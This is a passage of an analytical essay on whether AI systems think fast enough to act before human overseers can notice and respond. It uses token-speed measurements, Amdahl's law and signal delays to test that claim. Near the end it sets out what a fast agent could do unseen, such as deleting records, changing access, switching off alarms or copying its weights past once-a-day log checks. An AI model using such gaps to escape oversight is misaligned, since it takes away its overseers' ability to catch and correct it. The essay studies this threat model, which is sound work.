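Some of a model's work, however, has to happen in order. A large model has dozens of layers, and each layer needs the output of the one before. An ordinary language model also has to choose one token before it can finish computing the next. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measured Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models on the market, at 103 tokens per second (*Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). Each token therefore takes almost 10 milliseconds, during which a two-gigahertz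 clock ticks about 19 million times. That is enough to cancel the ten-million-fold advantage, and the model produces about 100 tokens per second, which is fewer than the number of times a neuron can fire in a second.

A defender of Critch's argument can maintain it without the factor of ten million. A civilisation a hundred times faster than people would still do a century of work every year, and people would struggle to keep up with it. But it would have only 10 seconds in one human perceptual moment, compared with eleven and a half days at a factor of ten million. The second premise therefore depends much more on the size of the factor than the general worry does.

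### Tokens in a tenth of a second

If a model writes *v* tokens per second, the number it writes in a perceptual moment of 100 milliseconds is

*n* = *v* × 0.1.

For comparison, people speak at about 150 words per minute, or 3.3 tokens per second. They read at 240 words per minute, or 5.3 tokens per second.

Fable 5.2 writes about 103 tokens per second, which is about 10 tokens, or eight words, in a perceptual moment. That is fast for a leading model on its standard service. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5* listed the fastest versions of those two models at 66 and 57 tokens per second. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that Anthropic promised a speed gain of up to 30 per cent over the 5.1 models, which is less than the increase from 66 to 103. Measured speeds probably vary with the load on the service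 and the settings used. Anthropic's fast mode, which is up to 2.5 times as fast, would let Fable 5.2 write up to about 26 tokens in a perceptual moment.

Specialized chips make a larger difference. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast writes up to 750 tokens per second on Cerebras's chips, or 75 in a perceptual moment. In a test by Artificial Analysis, Kimi K2.6 reached 981 tokens per second on the same kind of chip, 23 times the median for companies offering the model. It therefore writes about 4 tokens in a perceptual moment on a typical service and 98 on the fastest.

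Smaller models are faster still. *Enterprise AI Inference Groq LPX vs Cerebras CS-4* (Hart, 2026) reports up to 3,431 tokens per second on Groq chips for Gemma 4 31B, a mid-sized model with 31 billion weights. The Canadian start-up Taalas, which builds a model permanently into a chip's circuits, holds the record. Willison (2026), a software developer who has logged such speeds since 2024, noted in February that the first Taalas chip ran Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens per second.

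| Who or what | Tokens per second | Tokens in 100 milliseconds | Compared with speech | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person speaking | 3.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 150 words per minute |
| Person reading | 5.3 | 0.5 | 1.6 times | 240 words per minute |
| Claude Fable 5.2, standard service | 103 | 10 | 31 times | Test by Artificial Analysis |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast | up to 750 | 75 | 225 times | Cerebras |
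| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras | 981 | 98 | 294 times | Test by Artificial Analysis |
| Gemma 4 31B on Groq | up to 3,431 | 343 | 1,030 times | Hart |
| Llama 3.1 8B on a Taalas chip | 17,000 | 1,700 | 5,100 times | Taalas |

Fable 5.2 outpaces human speech by about as much as Critch's film slows people down, so the film gives a fair picture of the speed of today's leading models. Only the Taalas chip comes anywhere near Bostrom's factor of ten thousand. It could write about 1,275 words, or two and a half pages, in a perceptual moment.

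The Taalas chip is fast, but its model has only 8 billion weights and dates from July 2024. Willison notes that the company rounded the weights heavily to fit them in. Heise's *AI inference cast in silicon* calls the chip a technology demonstrator and attributes the speed figure to the manufacturer. Because the model is part of the circuit, a different model needs a different chip, although customers can adjust the model's behaviour with small add-on sets of weights.

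Large models might one day run as fast. *Taalas HC1* cites a simulation of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion weights, running across many such chips. The simulated system produced about 12,000 tokens per second for each user, or 1,200 in a perceptual moment. This is a reason not to rely on large models staying slow, though a simulation is weaker evidence than a working machine.

Speeds have so far risen much more for small models than for large ones. Willison's blog lists a model with 8 billion weights running at 1,050 tokens per second in July 2024, and the Taalas chip was 16 times faster 19 months later. Among large models, Cerebras ran one from the French company Mistral at 1,100 tokens per second in February 2025, slightly faster than it ran Kimi K2.6 in May 2026. Over that time, companies used their fastest chips to run better models at about the same speed.

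When a large language model took about 50 milliseconds per token, it produced two tokens in a perceptual moment and wrote six times faster than people speak. Some sceptics argued at the time that models thought at roughly human speed and might even become slower, since better models tend to be larger and larger models run more slowly on the same chips. They made an exception for some new kind of memory hardware, and Cerebras's chips fit that description. "Human speed" was never quite right for producing text, but it better described how long models take to solve a problem.

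### Why a token is not a thought

A person can see at a glance that a colleague is annoyed, or that a chess position is lost, without putting it into words, so counting the words people speak misses much of what they think. Counting a model's tokens misleads in other ways. For example, an agent may express its decision to approve or reject a payment in one token, which the count treats the same as the word "the".

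Models also differ greatly in how many tokens they use for the same work. On Artificial Analysis's standard set of tests, Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting generated 275 million tokens, nearly four times the median of 72.8 million for comparable models.

A model also doesn't always generate each token in a separate step, so tokens per second can overstate its serial speed. Cerebras speeds up Kimi K2.6 partly through speculative decoding, in which a quick method guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass. Diffusion models start with a passage of blanks, fill in some of them at once, and repeat until the text is complete. Willison timed an experimental Google model of this kind at 857 tokens per second in 2025. If such a model fills in a tenth of the text at each pass, it finishes a page in ten steps, however many tokens the page contains.

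For the second premise, it is more useful to know how long a model takes to think something through. At its highest effort, Fable 5.2 reasons in writing for nearly four minutes, or about 2,300 perceptual moments, before its answer begins. At 103 tokens per second, it can write about 24,000 tokens in that time, which a person would need two hours to say aloud. A typical task in the Artificial Analysis tests took the model 44 minutes, compared with a median of 13 minutes for similar models. Lower effort settings are quicker.

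The fastest chips don't bring deliberation down to a perceptual moment either. Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras took 5.6 seconds to return its full answer to a standard coding request of 10,000 tokens. Writing the 500-token answer took only about half a second, and the rest of the time went on reading the request and reasoning. In Cerebras's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast worked through the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, in 11 hours and 11 minutes (Er, 2026, *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*). That is an average of 16 seconds per question, though each question took longer if several ran at once. The older Claude Fable 5 averaged almost two minutes.

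Even a reply that needs no reasoning may not start within one perceptual moment. Ganglani (2026), in *Streaming TTFT Benchmark*, timed Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 290 milliseconds from request to first token, or about three perceptual moments. But Hart puts the delay before the first token at under 10 milliseconds on Groq's chips, which leaves time for Gemma 4 31B to answer a short question in about 300 tokens within one perceptual moment.

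### Prepared steps and deliberated steps

For decades, ordinary software has been able to do a great deal in a tenth of a second. A processor running at two billion ticks per second completes 200 million ticks in that time. A short script can delete thousands of small files in a perceptual moment, and trading programs send and cancel orders in far less. These are prepared steps, because somebody worked out beforehand what the program should do in each situation it might meet. With deliberated steps, the system looks at the result of one action before it decides on the next.

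A rough calculation gives the number of deliberated steps that fit into a perceptual moment. Suppose an agent has to issue a command of 20 tokens at each step, that it does no reasoning first, and that its tools respond instantly. The time per step is then the delay before the first token plus the time to write the command:

*t* = *d* + 20/*v*.

For Gemma 4 31B on Groq's chips, with *d* at 10 milliseconds and *v* at 3,431 tokens per second, *t* is about 16 milliseconds, so six steps would fit into a perceptual moment. For Fable 5.2, writing the command alone takes 194 milliseconds, so not even one step fits. Real tools also take time to respond, so each step would take longer for both models.

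The second premise therefore holds for prepared steps but not for long chains of deliberation in today's large models. The first premise also holds, but more weakly than the hardware comparison suggests. Leading models generate text about 30 to 300 times as fast as people speak, but they may need thousands of tokens for something that a person takes in at a glance.

A language model can combine the two kinds of steps by writing a program that then runs in an instant. Fable 5.2 takes about two seconds to write a 200-token script, and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast could write it in just over a quarter of a second, not counting any reasoning beforehand. A human programmer can also launch a script that finishes in less time than a blink, but the model can write the script faster and write another sooner if the first one fails.

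A script can handle only what its author planned for. If it meets an unexpected password prompt or missing folder, it stops or does something pointless, and the model that wrote it needs seconds or minutes to work out what to do next. A large model could partly get round this by writing a program that calls a small, fast model whenever something unexpected happens. Some judgement would then fit into a perceptual moment, but the small model's ability would limit its quality.

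The distinction matters to an overseer because a person can inspect a prepared chain before it runs. The model spends time planning and writes a program that a person could read, all before the tenth of a second in which the files disappear. That helps only if somebody reads the program before it runs, or if software holds it back until they do. Coding agents write and run scripts all day, and a harmful one may look much like the others.

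### What more copies add

A company can run thousands of copies of a model at once. If 10,000 copies of Fable 5.2 write at the same time, they produce about 100,000 tokens in one perceptual moment, or 75,000 words, which is as long as a novel. But each copy writes only about eight words and has no time to read what the others wrote, so no chain of reasoning is longer than that.

Cerebras hardware also processes tokens from many users at once. The company spreads the layers of Kimi K2.6 over about 20 machines, and each user's tokens pass through them in order. While one user's token is in one layer, other users' tokens are in the rest. James Wang, a marketing director at Cerebras, compares this to people queuing for bagels in a quote published by VentureBeat.

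*Superintelligence 5* compares working faster with adding more people, using the example of finding a fact on the internet. One person working ten times faster finds it in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching separately find it only a little sooner than one would. Groups need work that they can divide, and they lose time sharing what they find. The guide therefore suggests that a single fast mind could do anything a comparable group can, at least as well. A group might still have an advantage if its members know different things and try different approaches, though a fast mind could also vary its approach between attempts.

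In the discussion below the guide, Phil Goetz argued that extra minds may add almost nothing. Using four lists of significant advances in science and technology, Goetz found that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably grew by about as much. Other readers replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries first. Goetz instead attributed the decline to a limit on how many new results a scientific field can absorb. That limit would not hold back copies of a model that work on one assigned task and have their results checked automatically.

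Writing a long mathematical proof in a form that a computer can check is a good example of such a task. Many copies can share the work because the proof breaks into smaller statements. Once the agents have agreed on the exact wording of a statement, one of them can prove it while others rely on it, and a program can check each piece separately. Even if dozens of agents finished a very long proof in ten days, the job would take more than eight million perceptual moments.

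Copies do make such work harder to supervise. If 30 agents each write 100 tokens per second without a break, they produce 2,250 words per second in total, while one person reads four. More than 500 people would have to read continuously to keep up. Real agents spend part of their time waiting for tools, so the true number would be lower, but one overseer could still read only a small fraction of the text. In the condition *T* < *D* + *R*, adding copies may shorten *T* only a little if each step depends on the last. But it can lengthen both *D* and *R*, because people have far more to read before they notice a problem and understand what happened.

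## What limits the advantage of thinking faster

An AI agent spends only part of its working time generating text. It also waits for web pages to load, programs to finish and people to reply, and a faster model doesn't shorten those waits. The clock time *T* of a chain of actions therefore falls by a smaller factor than the thinking time does, often a much smaller one.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job helps less and less as the other parts come to dominate. Let *p* be the share of the original time that goes on work that can be sped up, and *s* the factor by which that work gets faster. Then

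overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 90 days of thinking and 10 of waiting, so that *p* is 0.9. If the thinking becomes ten times faster, it takes 9 days and the whole project takes 19. If the thinking becomes 1,000 times faster, it takes just over two hours, but the project still takes 10.09 days. The project can't take less than 10 days, however large *s* is. With the 1,000-fold speedup, waiting's share of the project rises from 10 per cent to 99 per cent.

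*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in chip design, works through a less favourable case. If writing the design takes 20 per cent of a project and becomes 20 times faster, the project becomes only 1.235 times faster. Even if writing the design took no time, the project would be only 1.25 times faster. The paper warns against reading this as a forecast, because AI agents may also speed up testing and debugging, which would raise *p*.

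Waits also overlap in real projects, as when a team writes one part while it tests another. The time a project takes therefore depends on its critical path, the longest sequence of steps in which each has to wait for the one before. In *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, a review of the limits and risks of fast computing, Anders Sandberg (2018) calls the length of this path an insurmountable barrier to how fast a given problem can be solved.

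The waits on the critical path therefore set a minimum for *T* in the condition for a sudden transition, *T* < *D* + *R*. If the waits add up to two days and the overseers need one day to notice and respond, the transition can't be sudden, however fast the system thinks.

### Signals

A signal that travels at speed *v* needs a time of *L*/*v* to reach a point at distance *L*, and the answer needs as long to come back. The delay is therefore

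2*L*/*v*.

Optical fibre carries signals at about 70 per cent of the speed of light, or 210,000 kilometres per second. A round trip to a computer 10,000 kilometres away, slightly further than from London to Tokyo, takes 20,000 / 210,000 = 0.095 seconds. That is nearly all of a long perceptual moment. Two exchanges in sequence take 190 milliseconds and cannot fit within one, even if the thinking takes no time. Real connections are slower because cables don't run straight and the equipment along the route adds delays.

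Distance slows an agent less when its target is nearby. An exchange with a computer 100 kilometres away takes about one millisecond, so about a hundred exchanges would fit into a perceptual moment. An agent can also send a program across the world once and let it run there without further instructions.

Large amounts of data also take time to move. An agent that copied itself to a computer outside its operators' control would have to transfer its weights. A model with a trillion weights, such as Kimi K2.6, takes up 500 gigabytes at half a byte per weight. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, the transfer would take almost seven minutes, or 4,000 perceptual moments. Sandberg cites a rule of thumb that users' internet connections get 50 per cent faster each year. At that rate, the same transfer would take a single perceptual moment in about twenty years. The agent could skip the transfer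 if the other computer already had a copy of the model, which is quite possible when anyone can download the weights.

Computing can speed up much more than communication can. Sandberg estimates that the switches in today's computers are about 100,000 times slower than the physical limit for ordinary matter, whereas signals already travel at or near the speed of light. As thinking gets faster, signal delays will take up a growing share of the time.

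### Sensors and machinery

A very fast observer also has trouble seeing. Light arrives as separate particles called photons, and a sensor that takes more readings per second catches fewer of them in each. Suppose one point of a camera's sensor receives 100,000 photons per second. At 50 readings per second, each reading catches about 2,000 photons, and random variation changes the count by about 2 per cent. At 50,000 readings per second, each catches about two photons, and the variation is about 70 per cent, so a single reading is almost useless for judging how bright the scene is. Sandberg writes that the world is "dim and noisy" to a fast sensor. Brighter light or a larger sensor helps, but an AI system watching an ordinary room can't control how much light reaches it.

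Machines are slow to respond as well. Sandberg gives a formula for the number of processor ticks between a command and the machine's response. The printed version divides by the processor's frequency *f*, which would mean that a faster processor waits for fewer ticks. The correct version multiplies by it:

*n* = (2/*v* + *K*) × *L* × *f*.

*L* is the size of the machine and *K* is its sluggishness, in seconds per metre. A robot arm one metre long that needs a tenth of a second to respond has a *K* of 0.1. A two-gigahertz processor waits 200 million ticks for it, of which only about 19 are due to the signal's travel time. A processor ten times faster would still wait a tenth of a second, or two billion ticks. Smaller machines usually respond sooner, so fast controllers gain most from small devices close to them.

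A controller can still use the time to make better decisions. Since the early 1970s, electronics have been able to decide in time whether to inflate an airbag, and Sandberg notes that faster electronics have since mostly made that decision more sophisticated.

### Experiments and people

Biology has some of the longest waits. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) models a three-year project with 24 months of thinking, 9 months of laboratory work that robots could speed up and 3 months of waiting for cells or animals to grow. It uses speed-up factors from the upper range of published reports, 100 for thinking and 25 for laboratory work. With both speed-ups, the project takes 3.6 months, and the share spent on biological waiting rises from 8 to 83 per cent. If only the thinking gets faster, the project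 still takes just over a year.

Even these factors may be overestimates. The researchers asked eight senior biomedical scientists about them, and seven thought the factor for carrying out experiments was too high. One pointed out that a study of an intervention's effect after three months has to last three months.

Simulations could replace some experiments, a possibility that Hebenstreit and colleagues deliberately left out. In the blog post *On Time Complexity in Technological Revolutions*, Yi Hein ranks fields by how easily their research could move onto computers, with mathematics first, then physics, chemistry and biology. That order is plausible, but a simulated cell is useful only if it behaves like a real one, which somebody has to check in a laboratory.

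Better thinking could also reduce the number of experiments a project needs. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that AI could improve itself very rapidly. He expects better methods of thinking to matter more than speed, because humans did not come to dominate other animals by having faster neurons. Faster thinking would then reduce the minimum time a project spends waiting for experiments only if the system used its extra thinking time to plan better ones.

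Other waits come from the way people organise their work. According to Hebenstreit and colleagues, ethics approval takes 50 to 138 days on average. In one study, peer review took 17 weeks, although each reviewer spent only about six hours on it. Nearly all of that time is spent in a queue, so an institution could shorten it by changing its procedures, which it can't do with the time a cell takes to divide.

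Human judgement may be the hardest of these waits to remove. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) treats it as the 1 − *p* term in Amdahl's law, the share of the work that doesn't speed up. In this model, AI agents take over the routine parts of a job, but a person has to think through whatever is new, and adding more agents doesn't make that person think faster. The paper's results come from simulations, so they show what follows if the new parts do require a person. An agent that could handle novel problems itself would not have to wait for one.

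### The objection to Critch

Several commenters on Andrew Critch's post *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps* objected to the idea that AI systems would act, as well as decide, ten million times faster than people. One of them credited the point to Nikita Sokolsky. Thinking 100 times faster doesn't make a drone fly or turn 100 times faster, and any step that depends on a person still happens at human speed.

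Another reader added that the energy needed for a movement rises with the square of its speed, so a drone would need at least 10,000 times as much energy to move 100 times faster. A drone that normally flies at 20 metres per second would have to fly at 2,000 metres per second, almost six times the speed of sound. Its motors and frame could not reach that speed, whatever was controlling it.

The objection refutes the literal picture of AI systems that build and dismantle things while people stand still. It is weaker for an AI agent that works only with computers, because nothing heavy has to move. But measurements show that even these agents often have to wait. The table gives the model's share of the total time in several kinds of digital work, and the most that the whole task could speed up if the model became infinitely fast and nothing else changed.

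| Task | Share of time taken by the model | Greatest possible speed-up | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short programming exercises | 99.87% | about 770 times | *JS²* |
| Answering questions by web search | 60–72% | 2.5–3.5 times | *JS²* |
| Tasks on several agent tests | at most 52–87% | 2.1–7.7 times | *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* |
| Operating a desktop computer | under 30% | 1.4 times | Chang and colleagues |
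| Automated machine-learning research | about 10% | 1.1 times | Chang and colleagues |

The figures for programming exercises and web search come from *JS²* (2026), a paper on running agents more efficiently. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) found that tools took 13 to 48 per cent of the time, and that a few tool calls took far longer than the rest. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) timed ten applications and found that tools and software environments took at least as much time as the model in five of them. In real use, agents' sessions often sat idle for minutes to hours between steps.

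These ceilings apply to today's tools and could rise, because most of the tools are programs, which engineers can also speed up. For example, Chang and colleagues cut the total time spent on searches by 19 per cent by storing earlier results. But the model's share of the time includes queuing for a free chip when a service is busy, which a faster model would shorten only indirectly.

In purely digital work, waiting therefore takes up anywhere from almost none to almost all of the time. A defender of Critch can point to the programming exercises, in which the agent only has to write and run code. A task that takes such an agent ten minutes could take less than a second with a fast enough model.

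Critch's defenders also replied that a fast system doesn't have to wait for people one at a time. It could hold thousands of conversations at once, give each person its full attention and hire people for any physical work. This shortens the wait if any of those people can give the system what it needs. Suppose people take eight hours on average to answer a message and are equally likely to answer at any moment. If the system writes to 1,000 of them, the first answer arrives after about 29 seconds on average. But if it needs a decision from one particular administrator, it still waits eight hours on average, however many other people it writes to.

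Writing to so many people also makes the system easier to catch. If each of them has a 1 in 500 chance of reporting the message as suspicious, the chance that at least one of the 1,000 reports it is 86 per cent. The system has reduced *T*, but it has probably reduced *D* as well.

### A year in a day

Gwern's essay *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* examines the same limits through a device from the Japanese cartoon *Dragon Ball Z*. Two people enter a sealed chamber that opens once a day, and a year passes for them before it opens again. They live 365 times faster than everyone else, and Gwern asks what use this would be in the real world.

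Gwern argues that the chamber would be of surprisingly little use. The occupants can't send or receive anything, so a researcher who needs one missing document may have to wait a year for it, and a broken laptop could ruin the stay. They also age a year for each day outside. If Google sent its programmers in, they would come out the next day with a year's worth of code, but others would still have to test it, review it and deliver it to customers. Computers would gain little as well. If a calculation can be split up, 365 cheap machines outside can do in a day what one machine does in a year in the chamber. The chamber would mainly suit self-contained projects in which being first is worth a lot, such as a hedge fund's research.

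A brain emulation that runs 365 times faster than a human brain seems to be in a similar position to someone in the chamber, but Gwern gives four reasons why the limits constrain it less.

- It can communicate with the outside world, and it can switch to another task while it waits for a reply.
- It runs on the outside world's power stations and chip factories, whereas people in the chamber have to bring their own supplies.
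- It can obtain new resources as it works, and has options for changing itself that a person lacks.
- It doesn't age, so it could study for twelve doctorates without giving up the best years of its life.

Gwern suspects that people who doubt the value of fast minds imagine a mind shut in the chamber. The comparison is a good reply to the view that a fast mind would be useless, but only the ability to communicate affects how soon a single chain of actions can finish. To an emulation running at 365 times human speed, a web page that loads in one second seems to take more than six minutes. The emulation can work on something else while it waits, so it gets more done overall, but the page loads no sooner. Gwern's argument is therefore better support for the claim that fast software would be productive than for the claim that it could finish any particular plan instantly.

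### The pressure to remove slow people

People could choose to remove the waits that depend on them. In the example of the 100-day project, once the thinking is 1,000 times faster, making it another ten times faster saves less than two hours, much less than removing one day of waiting. If the project has to wait for managers to approve each stage, a company in a hurry has a strong reason to drop some of the approvals.

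Gwern makes a similar argument against the idea that people will always stay in charge of specialised AI tools. As the tools get faster, the person using them accounts for nearly all of the time a task takes, so anyone who replaces that person with a system even slightly better at using the tools gains an advantage over competitors. Readers of Critch's post likewise called the objection about slow people "more worrying than reassuring", since people's slowness gives an advantage to AI systems that can do without them. Sandberg adds that the slowest participant sets the pace of an exchange, which gives fast systems a reason to deal mainly with one another.

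The strength of this pressure depends on what a competitor gains by being first. In share trading, a millisecond's lead can be worth a great deal of money, and no person approves each trade. A hospital or a builder gains much less from saving an hour and may lose far more from a mistake. Governments can also require delays, and Sandberg mentions proposals to slow stock markets for this reason.

A manager's approval takes time, but it also means that somebody looks at what the system is doing. Removing the approval shortens *T* and can lengthen *D*, and both changes make the condition for a sudden transition easier to meet.

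### What a very fast chain can still do

The table below assumes that thinking takes no time at all, and lists what would still keep an agent waiting.

| Action | What sets the time | Approximate clock time |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a setting on the same computer | Software and storage | A few milliseconds or less |
| One exchange with a computer 100 kilometres away | Signal speed | 1 millisecond |
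| One exchange over 10,000 kilometres | Signal speed | 95 milliseconds |
| Ten such exchanges in sequence | Signal speed | 1 second |
| Copying a model with a trillion weights | Connection of 10 gigabits per second | 7 minutes |
| Flying a drone 10 kilometres | Flight at 20 metres per second | 8 minutes |
| Getting a particular person's approval | When that person looks and decides | Minutes to days |
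| Finishing the three-year biology project | Growth of cells or animals | 3 months |

A long chain of actions fits into a perceptual moment only if it is digital, stays close to the computer it runs on and doesn't have to stop for long deliberation. In practice, the agent must have prepared the steps as a program, because today's large models are too slow to think between them. The agent also needs its passwords and permissions in advance, since asking a person for them would end the chain. Under those conditions, it could delete records, change who has access to a system or switch off an alarm before anyone could see it happen.

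An AI system could not build a machine, run a new biological experiment or persuade a particular person within a perceptual moment. Such actions give people more time to notice, but that helps only if somebody is watching. Transferring a model's weights in seven minutes takes thousands of times longer than a perceptual moment, yet an overseer who reads the logs once a day would almost certainly find out only after the transfer had finished.

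## "Real time" and the objection that it takes the human observer as its standard

Policy documents often call for people to monitor AI systems "in real time", and companies advertise software that translates speech or detects fraud in real time. Some writers on technology object that the phrase describes people rather than machines, because a process counts as real-time whenever a human observer notices no delay. The objection also applies to the warning about AI, which takes what people can notice "within one moment" as its standard for machines.

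### Two meanings of "real time"

In engineering, a real-time system is one that has to deliver its results by a deadline. Shin and Ramanathan explain in *Real-Time Computing* (1994), a survey of the field, that a late result is incorrect and that the deadline comes from whatever the computer controls. An airbag's controller typically has 15 to 30 milliseconds from the start of a crash to decide whether to inflate the bag. Inflation takes another 20 to 30 milliseconds, and the bag has to be full before the passenger's body reaches it, so the right decision would be useless if it came a fifth of a second later.

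Deadlines can also be much longer. Shin and Ramanathan describe an air-defence system that has to destroy an incoming missile within 15 seconds of detecting it. The system has 0.2 seconds to identify the missile and 5 seconds to assign an interceptor, which has to launch within another half second. A person can barely press a key at an expected signal in 0.2 seconds, so no one could identify the missile in time, but an operator might just manage to approve the interceptor in 5 seconds. Engineers call a deadline hard if missing it could be catastrophic, firm if a late result is merely worthless, and soft if a late result gradually loses its value.

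A faster system can be worse at meeting deadlines. In one of Shin and Ramanathan's examples, two processors share six tasks, one of which has to finish by time 16 and another by time 31. One schedule completes all six by time 26 but misses the first deadline. Another takes until time 31 and meets both. Only the slower schedule is acceptable in a real-time system, though most users would prefer the quicker one. Designers of real-time systems also try to avoid caches, small memories that make a computer faster on average, because nobody can predict exactly when a cache will help.

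The two meanings of the term cause confusion. Stankovic, Son and Hansson write that some users think a real-time database just needs to be fast, and that the people who design such databases disagree. Testing can't prove that a system will always be on time. Vardanega's lecture slides, *Real-time systems*, give the example of the first Space Shuttle flight in April 1981. The computers had a 1 in 67 chance of a brief overload during start-up, and it happened despite all the testing beforehand. By the engineers' definition, an ordinary chatbot is not a real-time system, however fast it writes. It may take two seconds or four minutes to respond, and its operator usually guarantees no deadline.

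In everyday use, seeing something in real time means witnessing it as it happens (McClay, 2024, *Real Time*), rather than in a recording or from memory. Strictly speaking, nobody does this, because every signal takes time to arrive. People who stream a football match often see each goal many seconds late, but they call the broadcast live until they hear a neighbour with a faster connection cheer first. Delay matters more in a telephone call, where engineers try to keep it below about 150 milliseconds in each direction because people start to talk over each other when it is longer.

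Human perception sets the time limit in the everyday sense of "real time", while in engineering the limit depends on the task. The two limits are the same when the task is to satisfy human senses. For example, a video player that shows 25 frames per second has to prepare a new frame every 40 milliseconds, and it has that deadline only because of how people see.

### Critics of real time

Christian Hubert's essay *real time* states the objection most directly by calling real time "human subjective time". Hubert is referring to the limits of the senses, which are closer to the perceptual moment than to felt duration. People say a computer responds in real time when they notice no lag, and whether they notice any depends on small delays in their nerves and on their habits of movement.

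McClay makes nearly the opposite complaint, that talk of "real time" treats clock time as what is real, at the expense of memory and reflection. Both objections can be right, because a clock measures the delay, but human senses determine how short it must be to count as no delay.

The German media theorist Wolfgang Ernst gives the objection a technical basis. In *Time-Criticality*, he calls a process time-critical if it fails without exact timing. An old television, for instance, produced a picture only if the receiver drew each line in step with the signal. Viewers could not perceive this timing, but a small error in it could break up the picture. Ernst points out that only measuring instruments can observe events this brief.

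Ernst goes further in *The Delayed Present*, arguing that technology contains "no present at all", only many processes with different delays. His best example is the electric spark, which had long been a symbol of a single instant. In the mid-nineteenth century, Berend Wilhelm Feddersen spread out a spark's light with a rapidly turning mirror, which showed that the spark was a series of fast oscillations. Ernst concludes that people and machines differ radically in their timing. People still think in terms of past, present and future, while electronic systems follow other patterns, sometimes with violent results such as the "flash crash" in automated share trading.

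The spark supports only part of this. It shows that what people take for an instant can contain a sequence of events, but Feddersen's mirror let a person see that sequence.

The French theorist Paul Virilio regarded speed as the defining quality of modern life and drew a political conclusion from it. *Paul Virilio and the temporal conditions of philosophical thinking* summarises his prediction that technology will displace human decisions from every part of society because human thought is too slow, and that programs will trade a share or fire a missile as soon as certain conditions hold. The prediction is hard to test because Virilio's terms often lack a real definition, as a reviewer for Times Higher Education complained. His examples also still involve human judgement, since somebody chose the conditions under which the program fires the missile. That person deliberated earlier, perhaps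 badly, and the program leaves no time to reconsider.

The philosopher Bernard Stiegler argued that people's sense of time has always depended on their devices, so there never was a purely human time for machines to invade. He worried instead that live global media might turn people's awareness of the present into an industrial product, the same for everyone. He sometimes wrote as if this had already happened and sometimes called it only a tendency. His theory implies that the change need not be permanent, because better devices could reshape people's sense of time.

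### Devices that keep human time

The history of computing counts against the idea that digital speed is opposed to human time. Early users handed over a stack of punched cards and came back hours later for the results. To let people work with a computer directly, engineers gave it interrupts, signals that make the processor pause its task when somebody presses a key, handle the keystroke and then resume. Real-time computing in this sense brought human pauses into the machine's work, and the processor then spends most of its time waiting for the person. If a typist strikes five keys per second, a two-gigahertz processor goes through 400 million clock cycles between one key and the next.

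Many later devices match the pace of human perception and action so closely that people stop noticing them. An experienced typist, for example, thinks about the sentence and forgets the keyboard. Nobody could use a computer this way if digital speed were inherently incompatible with human time.

AI may extend this kind of matching to much more complicated work. Unpredictable Patterns' *The Great Bifurcation of Time* compares a chatbot to an electrical transformer that steps down voltage, because it converts a computer's fast operations into text that people can read at their own pace. The essay predicts that fast and slow processes will separate into layers, as they already have in financial markets. Trading programs trade with one another in microseconds, while human investors make slower decisions and other software passes information between the two layers.

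This reply answers the claim that machines leave no room for human time, but it is a weaker answer to Virilio's concern about judgement. A slot machine matches its player's rhythm very closely, and gamblers who fall into its "zone" can play for hours without deciding to. The essay also acknowledges that when an AI system summarises fast events for an overseer, someone has to choose what the summary includes and when it arrives. If the summary omits an action that mattered, the overseer can miss it even while working at a comfortable pace.

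### One AI system, many time scales

Critics of Virilio also doubt that everyone's life is speeding up together. *Virilio's Notions of Dromology, Civilianisation of Military Technologies, and the Information Bomb* (Kuntsman, 2019) draws on the sociologist Judy Wajcman, who rejects the idea of a single time regime and describes many coexisting rhythms. *Media Infrastructures and the Politics of Digital Time* (Volmar and Stine, 2021) applies the same idea to technology. A smartphone's seemingly instant access to taxis and films is subject to slow connections, scheduled maintenance and rush hours. Volmar and Stine argue that digital systems coordinate many layers of time, the shortest of them far too brief for humans to perceive.

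An AI system has no single speed either. The table lists some of the processes in one, with approximate times.

| Process | Clock time | What a person can do while it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| One tick of a two-gigahertz processor | 0.5 nanoseconds | Nothing |
| One token from Claude Fable 5.2 | 10 milliseconds | Nothing |
| A tool call that loads a web page | 1 second | Notice it and perhaps press a key |
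| Reasoning before a difficult answer | Up to 4 minutes | Read about two pages |
| A long research or programming task | 1 week | Check the work daily and call meetings |
| Training a large model | Several months | Test interim versions, change the plan or stop |

The statement that "AI runs on a faster time scale" is too vague to be true or false, because the processes involved in AI differ enormously in length. A three-month training run lasts about 16 quadrillion processor ticks. In some respects AI systems are slower than people. Someone who makes a mistake at work can learn from it by the next morning. An AI agent can keep notes about its mistakes, but its weights usually stay the same until its developer trains it again, which may be months later.

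In *Ultra Instinct* (2025), Eric Jang of the robot maker 1X arranges decisions on a spectrum by how often they occur. Choosing which projects to pursue is near the slow end, choosing lunch is faster, and swerving to avoid a car is faster still. Reflexes and the control of a hummingbird's wings are too fast for people to follow. Jang measures the faster decisions in hertz, or times per second. Chatbots of 2025 took about half a second to begin an answer, which Jang counted as one to two hertz. People exchange signals in conversation at 5 to 10 hertz and direct their eyes, hands and feet at about 10.

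By this measure, chatbots were slower than the people who used them, and conversations with them had noticeable delays. They have since become quicker. Gemini 4 Argon begins an answer in 290 milliseconds, which corresponds to between three and four hertz. But a leading model that can write thirty times faster than people speak may still be slower than a person at noticing a frown.

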